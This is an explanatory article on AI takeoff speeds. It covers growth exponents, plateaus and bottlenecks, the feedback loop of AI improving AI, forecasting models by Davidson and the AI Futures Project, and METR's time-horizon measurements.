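# How fast AI capability grows: exponents, plateaus and bottlenecks between human-level and superhuman AI

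## Growth rates, exponents, plateaus and bottlenecks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have grown more capable for over a decade, and in some fields they already outdo human experts. If AI reaches roughly human level in every field, superhuman AI could follow within months, or it could take decades. Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI moves from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider both rapid change over months and slow shifts over decades, and judge that nobody can yet reliably forecast how fast AI will improve or where that improvement will stop.

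The length of a takeoff depends on how fast capability grows, and on whether growth speeds up, holds steady or slows down as capability rises. Much of the disagreement is about how strongly each gain in capability speeds up the next, and what bottlenecks slow growth.

### Two meanings of "a bigger exponent"

People often say that AI capability grows exponentially and that a bigger exponent would bring superhuman AI sooner, but "a bigger exponent" can mean two quite different things.

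Write A for capability and t for time. Exponential growth then follows the formula

A(t) = A₀·e^(kt)

where A₀ is the starting level, e is about 2.718 and k is the rate constant. A larger k gives a shorter doubling time, which equals 0.693 divided by k. With k at 0.693 per year, capability doubles every year and stands 32 times higher after five years. Twice that k gives a doubling every six months and a 1,024-fold rise over the same five years. The gap is enormous, yet on both curves each doubling takes exactly as long as the one before it.

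The other exponent appears in an equation for the speed of improvement:

dA/dt = k·A^p

The left side is the rate at which capability is rising at a given moment. The growth exponent, p, measures how strongly that rate depends on current capability, A. Doubling A multiplies the rate by 2^p. The rate doubles at p = 1, which gives the exponential above, quadruples at p = 2, and rises only about 1.4-fold at p = ½. Economists would call p an elasticity, since a 1% rise in capability raises the rate by about p percent.

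Changing k only stretches or compresses the curve in time, while changing p alters its shape. Takeoff can be fast without a large p. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that a tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of human-only progress into each year, which could be dangerous enough even if the curve kept the same shape.

The symbol r has different meanings in different papers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the growth exponent. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use r for the returns to research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In both papers, acceleration begins when r exceeds 1, but the two values are not interchangeable.

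### The family of curves

The table compares the curves that different growth exponents produce. Each curve starts at a capability of 1, and k is set so that capability reaches 2 after one year.

| Curve | p | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | takes twice as long |
| Polynomial (quadratic) | ½ | 3.3 | 5.0 | 9.4 | takes 1.4 times as long |
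| Exponential | 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 | takes the same time |
| Hyperbolic | 1½ | 5.8 | 68 | infinite since year 3.4 | takes 0.7 times as long |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | infinite | – | – | takes half as long |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 10 | varies | 3.6 | 5.6 | 8.7 | takes longer, until no doubling is left |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so existing capability neither helps nor hinders further progress. When p is between 0 and 1, growth is polynomial, and capability rises by a larger amount each year but a smaller percentage. The curve can still be very steep when p is just under 1. At p = 0.999, capability rises with roughly the thousandth power of time, and an exponential overtakes it only in the long run.

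Growth is exponential only when p is exactly 1, so economists call this a knife-edge case. Above 1, growth is super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising and each doubling takes less time than the last. In this equation, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. At p = 2, if the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on, for a total of two years. Mathematicians call the end point a singularity, and growth towards it is called singular growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that hardly anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Researchers take the predicted date of the singularity as a sign that the equation must stop fitting before then.

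Super-exponential growth does not have to end in a singularity, although it always does in the simple equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* replaces A^p with A·log(A), a function that rises slightly faster than A. Capability then squares at regular intervals, for example 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. The percentage growth rate climbs without limit, but capability is still finite on every date. So if a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be super-exponential, but the figures would not be enough to show that a singularity lay ahead.

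The logistic curve starts out close to an exponential and later flattens under a ceiling, because a slowing effect that is tiny at first grows with capability. In the table, it is a tenth below the exponential after two years and almost three quarters below after five. A higher ceiling would make the early difference smaller, so it is hard to tell from early data whether a ceiling exists.

### Bottlenecks and plateaus

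A bottleneck is an input or step that does not speed up with the rest and so limits the speed of the whole. Suppose one round of AI research takes ten months, with nine spent on thinking and programming and one on training a model, and nobody can shorten the training. If AI does the thinking and programming a hundred times faster, the round takes about 1.1 months. If AI does them instantly, the round still takes a month. The bottleneck limits the speedup to tenfold but does not stop the research.

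A plateau is a period in which capability stops growing or nearly stops, temporarily or permanently. A bottleneck instead limits how fast capability grows, and its effect depends on the form of the limit. A cap on the amount gained per year bends the growth curve towards a straight line, while a cap on percentage growth turns it into an exponential. Only a ceiling on capability itself flattens the curve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that a feedback loop in AI software must eventually plateau, since no such loop can accelerate forever, but this doesn't settle how far above human level the plateau would be.

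A bottleneck can also cause a plateau if the missing input stops growing and nothing can replace it. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but it also described such a plateau, in a world where superhuman intelligence never arrives because human brains turn out to be far more powerful than most people thought. In that world, engineers fail to automate chip design, and hardware performance begins to level off in the early 2000s. Hardware performance did not level off then, and Genewein and colleagues put the improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year over six decades.

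Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold back an AI-driven acceleration: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that inherently take time. Diminishing returns mainly affect the growth exponent, because each improvement takes more research than the last. The other three are bottlenecks. Economists know the problem of tasks that resist automation from the Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve most slowly come to dominate total cost. In AI research, the faster machines finish their share of the work, the more the overall pace depends on the share left to humans.

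### The feedback argument

The growth exponent matters because AI can help build better AI. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Those machines could design better ones in turn, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

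Good gave a reason to expect a loop but didn't show how strong it would be. A loop with p = ½ also fits his description, because each machine designs a better successor even though each doubling takes longer than the last. Calling this an "explosion" assumes that p is above 1, or at least that k is very large. Good also thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to appear in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument about design doesn't depend on it.

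Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems that do research enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further. They define an intelligence explosion as years of advances compressed into months or less. They expect the loop to run faster through software than through hardware, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres usually take years to manufacture and build.

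### What AI progress is made from

AI progress depends on computing power, data and research. Developers use computing power, or compute, to train models, run experiments and operate the finished models. The data include text from the internet, demonstrations by human experts and, increasingly, material generated by models, such as attempts at mathematics problems that a computer can check. Research is the search for better methods, which humans once did without help from AI.

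Automation makes compute and research work harder to separate, because an AI researcher is a program running on chips. Leading developers now employ thousands of people, but Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

Software efficiency is the amount of capability or AI labour that a given amount of computing power yields. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. In a report on takeoff speeds, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy gives the example that one arithmetic operation spent training an AI with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Doubling software efficiency therefore lets a company do as much as doubling its number of chips would.

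Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three yearly factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. These multiply to 11.25, which they round down to about tenfold a year. The first two factors together mean that physical computing power grows 3.75-fold a year, somewhat faster than software efficiency. But they also cite an estimate of about sixfold a year for algorithms, which would mean software efficiency grows faster.

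Steady exponential growth so far does not show that p equals 1. People chose to invest more, and that would have pushed capability up even if AI had contributed nothing to its own improvement. In the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model, new ideas get harder to find, but technology still grows exponentially because the number of researchers does. Several papers on AI progress start from this model. If AI has followed a similar path, capability growth could slow once spending and staff numbers stop rising, unless AI labour takes their place.

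More effective compute does not necessarily make AI more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines efficiency as research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, and capability as the share of research tasks that it can do at all. Standard growth models add all researchers together, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Adding copies of a limited AI may have the same weakness as adding first-year students. In the model, a lasting acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough.

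### "Human-level" and "superhuman"

Both the start and the end of the takeoff are imprecisely defined. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Open Philanthropy's definition is stricter, requiring a human professional's performance on nearly all of them. An AI could meet the first definition years before the second.

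Definitions of superhuman AI vary even more. Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs much faster, from a "strong" kind that also thinks better, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to a human insight. Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. In their example, tens of thousands of experts spend ten years on one problem, and the system reliably beats them in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the humans to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, which would keep raising the standard. Without a limit, the humans could even build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem.

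Real systems can also be above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, part of one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days.

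The length of a takeoff depends on the chosen end points. Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6* says that AI passes a "crossover" along the way, where most of the input to further improvement comes from the AI itself, and later reaches a level at which one system is as capable as all of human civilisation. Open Philanthropy counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. That takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, so a three-year takeoff under one definition is not equivalent to a three-year takeoff under the other.

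## How the exponent sets the time from human-level to superhuman AI

The length of a takeoff depends on how long each doubling of capability takes compared with the one before. In the equation dA/dt = k·A^p, where A is capability, the growth exponent p sets that ratio. Going from 2 to 4 adds twice as much capability as going from 1 to 2, and capability grows 2^p times as fast, so the second doubling takes 2 ÷ 2^p, or 2^(1−p), times as long.

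Calculus gives the same result. The equation rearranges to dt = dA/(k·A^p), and adding up these small intervals between A and 2A gives the doubling time:

T(A) = A^(1−p) · (2^(1−p) − 1) / (k·(1−p))

The doubling time depends on the starting level only through the factor A^(1−p), so starting twice as high multiplies it by 2^(1−p). At p = 1, the doubling time is 0.693/k at every level, although the formula itself gives 0/0.

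Write q for the ratio 2^(1−p) and T₁ for the length of the first doubling. The time for n doublings is then

T₁·(1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1)) = T₁·(q^n − 1)/(q − 1)

or just n·T₁ when q is 1. To predict the length of a takeoff from this equation, a forecaster needs the length of the first doubling, the growth exponent and the number of doublings between human-level and superhuman AI.

### A worked example

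Suppose AI has reached human level, its capability will next double in six months, and superhuman AI is ten doublings away, which makes it 1,024 times as capable as human-level AI.

| p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Total | Total if the first doubling takes 3 months | Total with a two-year plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 21 months | 121 months | 61 months | 145 months |
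| 1 | the same | 6 months | 60 months | 30 months | 84 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 1.7 months | 35 months | 17 months | 59 months |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 8 days | 20 months | 10 months | 44 months |

If the first doubling takes the same time, takeoff lasts ten years at p = 0.8 and less than two years at p = 1.5. The paths look much alike early on. The second doubling takes 6.9 months at p = 0.8 and 5.2 months at p = 1.2, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide, but the p = 0.8 path takes more than three times as long to reach superhuman AI.

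Halving the first doubling time halves every total, whatever the exponent. Equal increases in p save less time as p grows. Raising it from 1 to 1.2 cuts the total by 25 months, but raising it from 1.3 to 1.5 cuts it by only eight. No exponent can bring the total below the six months of the first doubling, so a takeoff of days or weeks requires a very short first doubling time as well as a large exponent. At p = 1.5, the first doubling would have to take about nine days for all ten doublings to take a month.

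Six months is a round number for illustration. If we measure capability by effective compute, which has recently grown about tenfold a year, a doubling takes about 3.6 months, and the four totals become 73, 36, 21 and 12 months.

### What a plateau adds

The last column of the table assumes that capability stops growing for two years at some point and then resumes at its previous speed. The delay is the same on every path, so it lengthens the fast ones by a far larger proportion. The path at p = 0.8 becomes a fifth longer, the exponential path two fifths longer, and the path at p = 1.5 more than twice as long. If growth is strongly super-exponential, the length of any stall could matter more than the exact exponent.

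A stall on a fast path could also be misleading. At p = 1.5, the first five doublings take 17 months and the last five take three months. If capability stalled for two years after the fifth doubling, at 32 times human level, it would reach 1,024 times human level three months after growth resumed. If growth resumed at a quarter of its former speed, this would take a year.

A permanent plateau would affect the timing of the takeoff only if it came below the superhuman level, in which case the takeoff would never finish.

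### How much depends on the distance

Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level from superhuman AI. This uncertainty matters enormously when p is below 1 and very little when p is well above it. Here are the totals for the same six-month first doubling over different distances:

| p | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | No end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 months | 121 months | 605 months | never finishes |
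| 1 | 30 months | 60 months | 120 months | never finishes |
| 1.2 | 23 months | 35 months | 43 months | 46 months |
| 1.5 | 17 months | 20 months | 20 months | 20 months |

Moving the goal from ten doublings to twenty adds 40 years at p = 0.8, five years at p = 1 and less than three weeks at p = 1.5. The exponent matters less when the goal is closer. The slowest path in the table takes about 2.4 times as long as the fastest over five doublings, and 30 times as long over twenty. Forecasters who use the same p can therefore differ by decades, and those who use different values can give similar dates, depending on where they place the goal.

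At p = 1.5, all the doublings after the twentieth fit into less than a day. The equation stops being believable well before then, because experiments and training runs take time. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists research on one such limit, the difficulty of splitting work among many AI researchers, which could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

### Davidson's models of 2023 and 2025

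Forecasters have tried to replace these illustrative numbers with estimates. In 2023, Tom Davidson built an influential early model for Open Philanthropy's report on takeoff speeds. The model divides AI software and hardware research into many tasks and uses an estimate of how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating a fifth of them to automating all of them. Automating tasks speeds up research, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate more tasks.

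With the settings Davidson chose, the model predicted AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. With the newer data and no change to its structure, the model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, examined the stage after full automation. They started with a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which raises research labour 900-fold. They assumed that the company gets no new computing power from then on, so all progress comes from software.

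Their equation for software, S, is

dS/dt = a·R^λ·S^(1−β), with R = (bL)^α·(cC)^(1−α)

Here R is research input, L is AI labour and C is computing power for experiments, while a, b and c are constants. The exponent α sets the weight of labour relative to computing power. The exponent λ allows for researchers who get in each other's way when many work in parallel, and β for improvements that get harder to find as software gets better. Better software means more AI labour, so L rises in proportion to S. With C fixed, the equation reduces to dS/dt = constant × S^(1 + λα − β), which is the simple growth equation with

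p = 1 + λα − β

Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β. These give a growth exponent of 1.05, so each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last. The returns to research, r, equal λα/β, or 1.2, which sounds like much faster acceleration than a reduction of about 3% in each doubling time.

Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling to keep software from growing to infinity. Each doubling lowers r by a fixed amount, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling, where software can improve no further. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress slows from then on. If r starts at 2.4, progress accelerates for almost three fifths of the doublings.

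### The three main parameters

The initial speed-up is the factor by which software progress quickens when the company first puts fully automated researchers to work. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated that this would speed up AI progress as a whole by between twofold and 20-fold, with a geometric mean of fivefold. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power, so they convert the fivefold figure to a tenfold speed-up of software. The researchers' answers about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied a factor of 28, and a calculation from the equation above gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, lower than all three estimates, and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI may already have made the easiest improvements.

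The assumed returns to research range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, based on computer vision data and a series of adjustments. This range gives roughly a 60% chance that progress accelerates at all after the initial jump.

The distance to the limits of software is the most speculative of the three. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28, software could become 10,000 times more efficient just by matching the brain. They widen this gap to between two and six factors of ten. They then consider how far learning could improve on the brain's:

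- The brain may have far too little data for its size, which could be worth anything from 10-fold to 100,000-fold.
- Better teaching material could add another 3-fold to 300-fold.
- Escaping the physical constraints on neurons could add 3-fold to 100-fold.
- Smaller factors include better coordination between copies and learning rules that evolution never found.

The high guesses multiply to 14 factors of ten, which Davidson and Houlden reduce to 10 factors of ten because some gains may overlap. The total room for improvement is then 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

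### The simulation and its results

Each run of the simulation draws a value for each of these parameters and for the returns to parallel labour, λα. It divides a recent software doubling time of three months by the initial speed-up, so the first doubling takes 11 days at the median speed-up. It then advances one doubling at a time, adjusting r and the doubling time after each.

Davidson and Houlden express their results in years of AI progress at the recent rate, which includes gains from both computing power and software. Fitting three such years into one means making six years' worth of software progress in that year. The table compares their results with the odds if software progress stayed at its initial faster pace and never hit a ceiling.

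| Progress at recent rates | Full simulation | Initial speed-up held constant |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years within one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 0% |

The model's best-known result, a roughly 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one year, follows almost entirely from the assumed range for the initial speed-up. The feedback loop barely changes the odds over a full year because some runs accelerate while others slow down or approach the ceiling, and these effects nearly cancel. Over four months, however, feedback doubles the chance of three years of progress and makes ten years possible.

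Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as it has recently been, and could be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works, because that would require efficiency to improve by about 30 more orders of magnitude. OpenAI went from GPT-2 to ChatGPT in three years, and from ChatGPT to the reasoning model o3 in another three. Six years of progress is roughly a million-fold increase in effective compute. By one estimate they cite, that increase could turn 30,000 expert-level AIs, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

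Davidson and Houlden test the model's simplifications with two variants. In the first, companies must retrain their models from scratch, and training runs have to get shorter as progress speeds up. This barely changes the results. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. They suggest the increase is due to two other changes in this variant, which starts further from the ceiling and with higher returns to research.

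One reader objected that the equations, probability distributions and simulations look far more rigorous than the evidence behind them. For instance, fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm are estimated at 3-fold to 30-fold. The reader asked why not 300-fold or three million-fold, which known physical limits hardly rule out.

Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that most of the paper is about estimating the inputs from several angles. Writing the assumptions as code also lets critics change them and see how the results change. But Davidson largely agreed with the objection about the limits of software, called that part of the estimate "especially ungrounded" and accepted that a much wider range would be reasonable, which would put more weight on very dramatic explosions. Davidson still thought the figures were somewhat informative, because ten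 factors of ten is a very large gain by the standards of past technologies and returns might well fall below 1 before software improved that much.

The objection weakens the higher figures more than the lower ones, because even the nearest ceiling in the assumed range leaves ample room for three years of progress but not for ten. But the lower figures depend on the initial speed-up, and much of the evidence for that is also guesswork by a handful of researchers. Davidson and Houlden themselves advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

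### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

Some forecasters expected a faster takeoff. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that scenario's median.

The model behind *AI 2027* tracks "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research. Each doubling of uplift takes about 70% as long as the one before. If uplift is the measure of capability, this gives a growth exponent of about 1.5, which matches the row with the fastest growth in the worked example.

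In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as their group's AI 2027 scenario had predicted. They later raised this figure to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation stretches the whole curve in time, as a smaller k would, without changing its exponent.

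In December 2025 the group replaced the model with one that does change the shape. It separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. Once AI has automated coding, extra coding ability helps less and less, because a fixed supply of computing power limits the number of experiments. Further acceleration depends mostly on taste. The AI Futures Project estimates how strong that acceleration will be from three things: how much more the best human researchers get out of each experiment than typical ones, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

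With median settings, when only taste is improving, each doubling of uplift takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to a growth exponent of about 0.74. In the worked example, takeoff lasts 19 months if each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, and 13 years if it takes 1.2 times as long. The group revised its view mainly because historical data on how fast AI has moved through the human range suggested that taste would improve more slowly. The uncertainty is still wide, with successive doublings getting faster in 38% of the simulations and 17% of the simulations at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*.

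The model's takeoffs are faster than the taste ratio alone implies, because computing power keeps growing and coding still contributes a little. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from full coding automation to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three. With Lifland's settings, the model's probabilities were 26% and 43%. Lifland raised them mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and in automating the wider economy. Superintelligence here means AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

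Assumptions about the shape of growth also affect when the takeoff begins. The AI evaluation organisation METR studies the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for relying on a parameter that sets whether time horizons grow super-exponentially. Changing that parameter could move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged the weakness and added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates.

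The August update also made very fast takeoffs less likely, partly because it no longer assumed that companies could benefit from better algorithms without spending time training a new model to use them. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also added a 25% chance that takeoff lasts at least six months, regardless of the model's output, to allow for slow steps the model might still be missing. However, early results from a new test of research taste led Lifland to assume slightly faster improvement.

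### The forecast of November 2026

Three months later, the group moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. No superhuman AI researcher existed when they wrote, so if that deadline is met, the step from automated AI research to top-expert ability in virtually every field will take less than 14 months.

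Their main evidence was a METR report on Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They calculated from it that AI had already sped up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. When they kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

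An earlier start tends to go with a faster takeoff in this model, because some assumptions produce both. In the December 2025 version, 35% of the simulations that reached superhuman coding in 2027 had doublings that shortened faster than in *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo doubted this link at the time and thought a later takeoff might be extremely fast, since much more computing power would be available by then.

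Other researchers also inferred short takeoffs from the METR report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that compounding acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year, but called this extrapolation naive. A simple model by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues cite, also gives about a year, but only if improvements in AI software can keep progress accelerating without more computing power.

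Much of the remaining disagreement is about that condition. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that evidence that AI will soon automate research does not necessarily show that progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson updated strongly towards earlier automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress later. In terms of the growth equation, the METR report is stronger evidence about how soon the takeoff starts and how short its first doubling will be than about p.

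The group's forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that they wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the effect of such waits in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because companies wait again with each new model, but it is still modest because they continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

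Stopping one activity while others continue can have even less effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) models a six-week delay to pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a huge amount of data, while other research continues. The delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. A two-year plateau like the one in the worked example would therefore require nearly all sources of progress to stall together.

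## What public capability scores show, and how the scale changes the curve

The growth equation represents capability as a number, but intelligence has no agreed unit, and researchers disagree about what to measure. Most tests count the tasks an AI can do. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks efficiently, so if two systems reach the same score, the one that needed less data and computing power is more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a second problem that gets less attention. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to assign numbers to the ranking, and the shape of the curve depends on which numbers they choose.

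### Linear and exponential progress in chess

Chess programs have gained Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength, at a roughly steady rate. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. Ignoring draws, every 400 Elo points multiply those odds by ten. Steady Elo gains therefore mean roughly exponential growth in the basic measure, though some papers contrast chess's linear progress with faster growth elsewhere in AI.

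Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 Elo points every few years. Its rating rises in a straight line, while its odds of winning rise from 1:1 to 10:1, then 100:1, then 1,000:1. The same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds, and it is unclear whether either scale is the right one.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has a fixed unit like the degree Celsius, so one extra point doesn't always mean the same amount of extra capability. Without such a unit, Lewis argues, we cannot tell whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". This is a strong objection to claims about the shape of progress in general. It matters less when we care about the measured quantity itself, such as hours of human work or the speed of research.

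### What survives a change of scale

Suppose capability A follows the equation dA/dt = k·A^p, and someone decides to measure B = A^m instead, where m is a positive number. The equation for B is then

dB/dt = m·k·B^(1 + (p−1)/m)

Raising every score to a positive power m changes the growth exponent from p to 1 + (p−1)/m. If p is 1.5, squaring the scores lowers it to 1.25, and taking square roots raises it to 2. An exponent is therefore meaningful only for a particular measure. For instance, the exponents of about 1.5 and 0.74 in the AI Futures Project's models apply to uplift, not intelligence. However, this kind of rescaling never moves the exponent from one side of 1 to the other, and exponential growth stays exponential with a different rate constant.

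Logarithms change the curve more. With B = log(A), the equation becomes

dB/dt = k·e^((p−1)·B)

At p = 1 the right side is k, so exponential growth in A is linear growth in B, as in chess. When p is above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date, and so does B, because the logarithm of A grows without limit as A does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. Switching between similar measures can change whether growth is exponential, but not whether it is singular.

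Scores from a limited period cannot establish whether growth is singular, but a sudden change of pace is easier to detect and remains visible after a smooth change of scale. Changing the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so if progress abruptly doubles its speed on one scale, it does so on the other. A gradual bend is weaker evidence of a change of pace, because some change of scale will always straighten it.

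### How METR measures time horizons

The time horizon uses human working time as its scale. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether an AI can do it. AI agents often seemed to fail at long tasks more because they could not string many steps together than because they lacked the skill for any single step.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, asks them to complete tasks as quickly as possible and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI agent then gets six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve to the results:

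log(P/(1−P)) = α − β·log₂(t)

P is the AI's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, α is higher for more capable AIs, and β measures how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is 1.39, so the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

That factor can be large. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 14 hours for a 50% success rate and one hour for 80%. Reliability falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a modest change in the required success rate changes the horizon a lot.

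A time horizon measures task length by how long humans take, not by how long an AI can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An AI's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

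The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. They come with full instructions, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new freelancer than for someone who already knows the project. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

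### The trend since 2019

METR's original study found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and METR saw no slowdown like the one an S-curve would produce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Growth per year, enlarged set |
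|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time is shorter for recent models on both sets of tasks, which suggests that progress sped up. But some of the difference between the two sets' results comes from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

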